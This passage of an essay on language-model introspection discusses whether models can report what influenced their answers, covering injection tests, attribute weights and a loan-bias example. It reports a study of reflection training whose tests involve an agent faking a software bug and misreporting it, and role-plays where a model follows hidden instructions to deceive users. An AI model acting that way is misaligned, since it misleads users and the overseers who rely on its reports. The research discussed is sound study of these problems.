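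The model did not add 36 and 59 the way its explanation describes, though that method works and the model could have learned it from textbooks. The model learned to add through adjustments to its weights, and it could run the resulting procedure without representing that it has two parts, just as Cummins's repairer can run a rule about plugs without having it as a belief. If nothing in the model represents the procedure, introspection cannot reveal it.

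The addition case is therefore closer to the strict question than concept injection is, because the model may have no state that stands for what we are asking about. In an injection experiment, researchers add a state that stands for bread and test only whether the model can detect it.

### Direct access or a good guess

A model can produce a correct report of what influenced it in at least three ways. It may have access to the state it describes, use general information about what usually causes such answers, or infer the influence from its own behavior. The wording of the report won't show which of these produced it.

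One way to find out is to compare the model with an observer that has the same evidence but no access to the model's internal states. The students who hadn't read the passage about the crib provided this comparison for people. Lederman and Mahowald cite a similar study by Binder and colleagues (2025), in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. Since the second model had seen how the first behaved, the difference suggests that the first had some further source of information. But they also cite Song and colleagues (2025), who found no introspection about linguistic knowledge in some smaller models.

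A system can have an advantage over an observer without reading its own internal state. A model that is asked how it would answer a question can work out its answer and report that. Its advantage comes from being the system in question, just as you can find out whether you can touch your toes by trying.

Changing the state while keeping everything else the same is a better test. Researchers could inject a preference for risk and check whether the model gambles more and also describes itself as a gambler before it has made any choices it could look back on. If it did both, its description would probably depend on the preference. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Bozoukov and colleagues (2025) found that a single vector in a model's activations can capture this kind of self-description, which makes the test practical. For attribute weights, researchers could reduce how much noise affects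 a model's choice of apartments and ask for the weights again. If the model still reported a weight of −2 for noise, it would be repeating something it had learned rather than describing how it now decides.

By these standards, there is decent evidence that models have some direct access to what is present in them, though this access is unreliable and easy to confuse. The evidence that they have direct access to what influenced them is weaker. Plunkett's result is encouraging, but it concerns one kind of decision, in which a few numbers describe everything that matters.

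### Training models to report

If models report their influences poorly, developers might train them to do better. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to explain their decisions more accurately and found that the improvement carried over, at least to some degree, to other complex decisions, including ones the models hadn't learned through fine-tuning. This transfer matters because memorizing the right answers for particular decisions wouldn't help a model explain new ones.

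Such training requires someone to know the right answers first. To train the lender to report its half point for religion, a developer must first measure the half point by another method, such as comparing pairs of applications. Training can then make the method less work to use or extend it to similar cases. But if developers reward explanations that merely seem right to them, they will train the model to give the sort of explanation that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave.

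Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to reflect on its conduct and found that this changed what it did. They call the method counterfactual reflection training, and tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They took 10,000 tasks and stopped the model partway through each one.
2. They added a question such as what the most honest thing to do now would be.
3. They had the original model write a reflection, with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, in front of it.
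4. They removed the principles and trained the model to write the reflection without them. The training applied only to the reflection, and not to anything that the model did in the task.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarize its progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (admitting the fake) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). In another test, the model played roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as by exaggerating legal risks to bring in more fees, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

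After the training, words like "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the model's J-space while it read the test prompts. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the vectors for such words. In the test with the faked bug, the trained model's score went back up to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25, so the new concepts seem to account for most of the improvement. The other test is less clear because both models' scores rose, the trained model's from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. Part of the trained model's increase may therefore have come from the deletion making deception more likely in general.

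The reflections used in this training came from a list of principles, and nobody checked whether they matched the model's reasoning when it was interrupted, so the training didn't teach the model to observe itself. If the model now reports that honesty matters to how it acts, that may well be true, but because the training changed its behavior to fit the reflections. Such training could be very useful for making a model behave well, but it doesn't help us find out what shaped the model's earlier answers. It might even remove the evidence, since it alters the model that gave them.

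### When there is nothing to read

Better training can't give a model access to an internal state it doesn't have. Suppose a model fine-tuned on the Denver recipes gives five minutes as the time to boil an egg, without representing altitude. If we ask whether altitude influenced its answer, it has no representation of altitude to report. It can still correctly infer that altitude did, for example from the facts that most cookbooks give three minutes and that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. But anyone who had read its answer and knew those facts could make the same inference.

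Once the model has made this inference, something in it does represent altitude. Researchers should therefore record the activations for the original answer before they ask about it. Otherwise, they may mistake this new representation for one that was there when the model chose five minutes.

A model that can run copies of itself could also test for influences, by changing one feature of a prompt and comparing the answers. A single retry wouldn't tell it much. In the loan experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, roughly 220 of 2,500 decisions flipped toward approval when the application mentioned a minority religion, and 130 flipped away from it. If the model had tried only 100 pairs, it could have expected about nine flips one way and five the other. McNemar's test would then give

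X² = (9 − 5)² / (9 + 5) ≈ 1.1

which is well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. It would need around 400 pairs before the expected difference reached that level, and it would have to think of testing religion in the first place.

Even if the model tested itself successfully, the results would establish only influence. They could show that it favors certain applicants, but not whether the preference came from old loan decisions, its developer's instructions during training or something else. To find the source, someone would have to examine the training data or train another copy without the suspected examples. Similarly, the grandson in Denver can boil eggs for different times and confirm that five minutes works best in his kitchen, but he would have to ask his grandmother how the family arrived at that number.
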